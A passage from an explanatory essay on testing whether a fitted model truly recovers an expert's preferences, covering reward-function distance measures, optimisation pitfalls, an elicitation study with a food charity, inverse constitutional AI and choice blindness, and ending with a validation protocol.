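A researcher can also compare two fitted functions directly. Much of the work on this comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to maximise the score that a reward function gives it. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) explains why watching what the program does is not enough. Suppose a user prefers A to B and B to C, but the program has learned to prefer A to C and C to B. The program will correctly choose A whenever it is available, but if A is unavailable, it will choose C, the user's least favourite.

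Their measure, called EPIC, works in two steps. It first removes any bonuses that cancel out over a long sequence of actions, such as points for moving towards a goal that the program loses again by moving away. These bonuses never change which course of action is best. It then calculates the correlation ρ between the two functions over a chosen range of situations and converts it into a distance:

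distance = √((1 − ρ) / 2)

The distance is 0 between two functions that differ only in scale, an added constant or bonuses of this kind, and 1 between exact opposites.

The reviewer makes single choices between proposals, not sequences of choices, so only the second step matters for her. If novelty and feasibility are uncorrelated and equally spread out, her function, 0.6n + 0.4f, has a correlation of 0.83 with the novelty-only model, and the distance is 0.29. In the round where feasibility was always 10 minus novelty, the distance is 0. The range of proposals therefore matters as much here as it does for held-out accuracy. Gleave and colleagues proved that a small distance guarantees little regret (the loss from acting on the wrong function), but only if the chosen range covers the situations that will arise.

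Two later papers propose measures that take account of which situations can follow from which actions. *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* (2022) introduces DARD, because EPIC may evaluate a learned function on situations unlike any in its training data, where its values are unreliable. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) defines a family of measures that equal zero exactly when two functions rank every possible way of behaving in the same order. It proves that these measures set both an upper and a lower limit on worst-case regret, as a share of the gap between the best and worst possible results. EPIC guarantees neither limit. Across 49,152 pairs of functions in small random environments, the correlation with regret was 0.86 for a STARC measure and 0.78 for both EPIC and DARD.

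But estimated distances can be much too high. In a simulated robot-arm task, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between two functions whose true distance was zero. The estimates for three other functions, which were different, ranged from 1.26 to 1.71, so the ranking was still correct.

The main difficulty with a real expert is that the true function is unknown, so we can't measure a model's distance from it. A statistician can still use these distances to score a method on simulated experts, or to see whether models fitted to two halves of a reviewer's answers agree. Gleave and colleagues suggest grouping models from different methods or data, reasoning that a larger group is more likely to be right. But models can also agree because they make the same mistake. For example, several models of the first funding round could all leave out feasibility.

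*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) describes a measure that does not require knowing the true utility function. It compares how a reward function and a person rank the same pairs, on a scale from −1 to 1. Without ties, the coefficient is twice the accuracy minus one, so 75% accuracy gives 0.5. Like accuracy, it therefore tests predictive recovery.

### New kinds of options and optimisation

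A harder test is to fit the model to one kind of option, such as physics proposals, and test it on another, such as biology proposals. A model that matches the reviewer's actual rule should still predict her choices, while one that fit only because of a coincidence among the physics proposals probably won't. A failure is harder to interpret than a success, because she may weigh novelty differently in biology.

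Using a model to search for the best option is harder still. Suppose a model ranks 10,000 proposals perfectly except for ten absurd ones, which it scores above all the others. Only about 0.2% of random pairs include an absurd proposal, so a test on 500 random pairs would contain about one such pair. But if a funder selects the ten proposals the model scores highest, all ten will be absurd.

*The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a low enough test error guarantees low regret. It also proves that for any fixed level of error, there are realistic sets of training data for which optimising the learned function can still go badly wrong, so no single accuracy figure is a safe pass mark in every setting. In related experiments, *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Duan and colleagues) found that learned reward functions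 could fail when researchers reused them to train a new program from scratch.

The direct test is to search a large pool for the proposals the model scores highest, mix them with ordinary ones, and have the reviewer compare them without knowing which are which. The program that optimised MolSkill's score would have failed this test as soon as it began to produce invalid molecules. Passing the test is reassuring only for searches of about the same size, since a search through a million proposals may find errors in the model that a search through ten thousand missed.

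### Asking the expert to judge the model

All the tests so far measure the model against the reviewer's choices, so a model that copied her favouritism towards famous laboratories could pass every one. A test of reflective recovery must let her reject either the model or her own earlier choices.

Lee and colleagues modelled how staff, donors, volunteers and recipient organisations would allocate donations at 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that matches surplus food with organisations that need it. Each participant answered 40 to 50 questions about which of two organisations should get a donation, based on factors such as travel time, poverty and the date of the last donation. The researchers fitted a weighted sum to each person's choices. In a second session, participants wrote their own scoring rules. Thirteen of them then answered another 50 to 100 questions to retrain their fitted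 models.

In the third session, participants saw graphs of both models, labelled only X and Y. A researcher went through every test pair on which the models disagreed with each other or with the participant. Of the 15 people who finished, 10 decided the learned model represented their beliefs better, and 5 preferred the rule they had written. If everyone had picked at random, at least 10 would have favoured the learned model about 15% of the time.

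For the 14 people with complete data, the learned models correctly predicted an average of 83% of 50 new choices, and the written rules predicted 78%. For one participant, R2, the learned model predicted 90% of his choices and his written rule 76%, so held-out accuracy alone would have favoured the learned model. R2 still chose his written rule because he trusted principles more than his own case-by-case answers.

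F3, a member of the charity's staff, instead chose the learned model. Her written rule emphasised poverty and income, while her answers emphasised travel time because the questions made her think of day-to-day operations. The written rule appealed to her as an ideal, but she thought the learned model was the better guide in practice. Someone else in her position could reasonably have chosen the written rule.

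Some of the choices used to fit the learned models already reflected deliberation. One volunteer, V1, had at first sometimes favoured large organisations and sometimes small ones. While writing his rule, he decided that size shouldn't matter, and he then tried to apply that decision in the second round of comparisons. Many participants also said they chose the learned model because they had built it last and it reflected their current thinking. The study is good evidence that people can use a fitted model to examine their own views, but weaker evidence that choices reveal those views better than written rules do.

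### Putting preferences into words

An expert can't judge a neural network by looking at its internal settings. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) try to solve this by turning a record of choices into a short list of written principles. This reverses constitutional AI, a training method in which developers give a language model a "constitution", a list of principles for judging answers.

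A language model first generates principles that could explain the choice in each pair, such as "select the more polite output". The method groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. A language model then applies each remaining principle to many pairs, and the method keeps the principles that reproduce the most choices. Finally, a language model uses the finished list to predict choices.

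Findeis and colleagues ran a simulated-expert check with artificial choices that followed known principles, such as preferring cats to dogs and lemon ice cream to raspberry. Their method often found principles close to the real ones. The test was easy, though, because each choice illustrated only one principle, so the principles never conflicted.

A second check tested whether the language model was ignoring the list and predicting choices from its own preferences. The researchers reversed every choice in a set of human judgments and extracted a new list from some of the reversed choices. GPT-4o predicted 66% of the remaining reversed choices correctly with the list and 27% without it, so the list carried information about the choices.

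Even an accurate list of principles may leave out what the reviewer couldn't state. "Prefer novel proposals" and "prefer feasible proposals" are both true of her, but neither gives the value of w. *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction* (Clifford, Amir and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this omission matters by comparing two ways of applying the same principles. In one, a language model read the whole list. In the other, a simple rule gave each relevant principle one vote. The two methods made the same choice only 73% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Filtering out weak principles and rewriting vague ones raised agreement to 78%. Different language models also disagreed about which answer a given principle favoured.

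Findeis and colleagues warn that several lists of principles may fit the same choices equally well, and that a principle can match people's choices without having influenced them. In one dataset, some lists included a preference for wordy answers, which the people judging probably never consciously had. Such lists are useful for reflection because a person can see an unwelcome pattern and reject it, but they don't necessarily show how she decided.

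### When people accept a false account

An expert may also agree with a model because it sounds plausible. In the original experiment on choice blindness, people chose the more attractive of two faces. The experimenter sometimes used sleight of hand to present the rejected face as their choice and asked why they had chosen it. Participants reported the swap in only 13% of these trials, according to *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025). In the rest, they appeared to accept the face and gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

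*Aligning to Illusions* (2026) repeated the test with 50 people who compared pieces of AI-written text. Each person experienced four swaps, and 39 people reported none. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) describes studies in which people liked the rejected option more after a swap. Showing an expert a false account might therefore fail to test her preferences and also change them.

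Grassi and colleagues doubt that people are as blind as this suggests. When participants in their study chose between photographs or faces, their pupils widened after swaps, whether or not they said anything. Many participants noticed but kept quiet, for instance because they thought they had pressed the wrong key. People noticed swaps more often when the two pictures differed clearly in quality. Experts judging work in their own field may likewise notice more than people comparing unfamiliar texts.

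An expert may miss an error in a recovered model or be too polite to mention it, so her silence does not show that she agrees with the model. One remedy is to show her several unlabeled models, including a decoy with deliberately wrong weights, and tell her in advance that some are wrong. She should also predict what each model will choose from some new pairs, to show that she has understood it. If she endorses the decoy as readily as the fitted model, her endorsement is weak evidence for the fitted model.

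### Why good outcomes are not evidence of recovery

A funder can reasonably decide whether to use the model by checking whether the projects it scores highly succeed. But the result depends on the reviewer's skill as well as the quality of the model. A model can also predict outcomes well without representing anyone's judgment, as the success of equal weights showed.

Conversely, a perfect model of a reviewer with poor judgment will choose poor projects. But if she values bold ideas even when they fail, a low success rate is not evidence of poor judgment.

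### A protocol

A statistician who wanted to check a model of one expert could proceed in this order:

1. Simulate experts with known weights, including some who use other rules, and redesign the questions if the method can't recover those weights.
2. Collect the expert's choices on pairs in which the criteria vary independently. Randomise the positions, and repeat some pairs after enough time for her to forget them.
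3. Estimate the ceiling from the repeated pairs. If it is close to 50%, stop, because there is little to recover.
4. Fit the model and several rivals, and compare them on proposals that were not in the fitting data. Include trivial rules in the comparison.
5. Find pairs on which the best models disagree, ask the expert about them, and refit.
6. Test the surviving model on a new kind of option and on its own favourites from a large pool.
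7. Show the expert the model, a decoy and the disputed pairs. Record separately where she rejects the model and where she rejects her own choice.
8. Some weeks later, ask her about new pairs, to see whether the views she endorsed have lasted.

If the expert has time only for the first four steps, the statistician can report how well the model predicts her choices, but should not present the model's weights as the expert's own.
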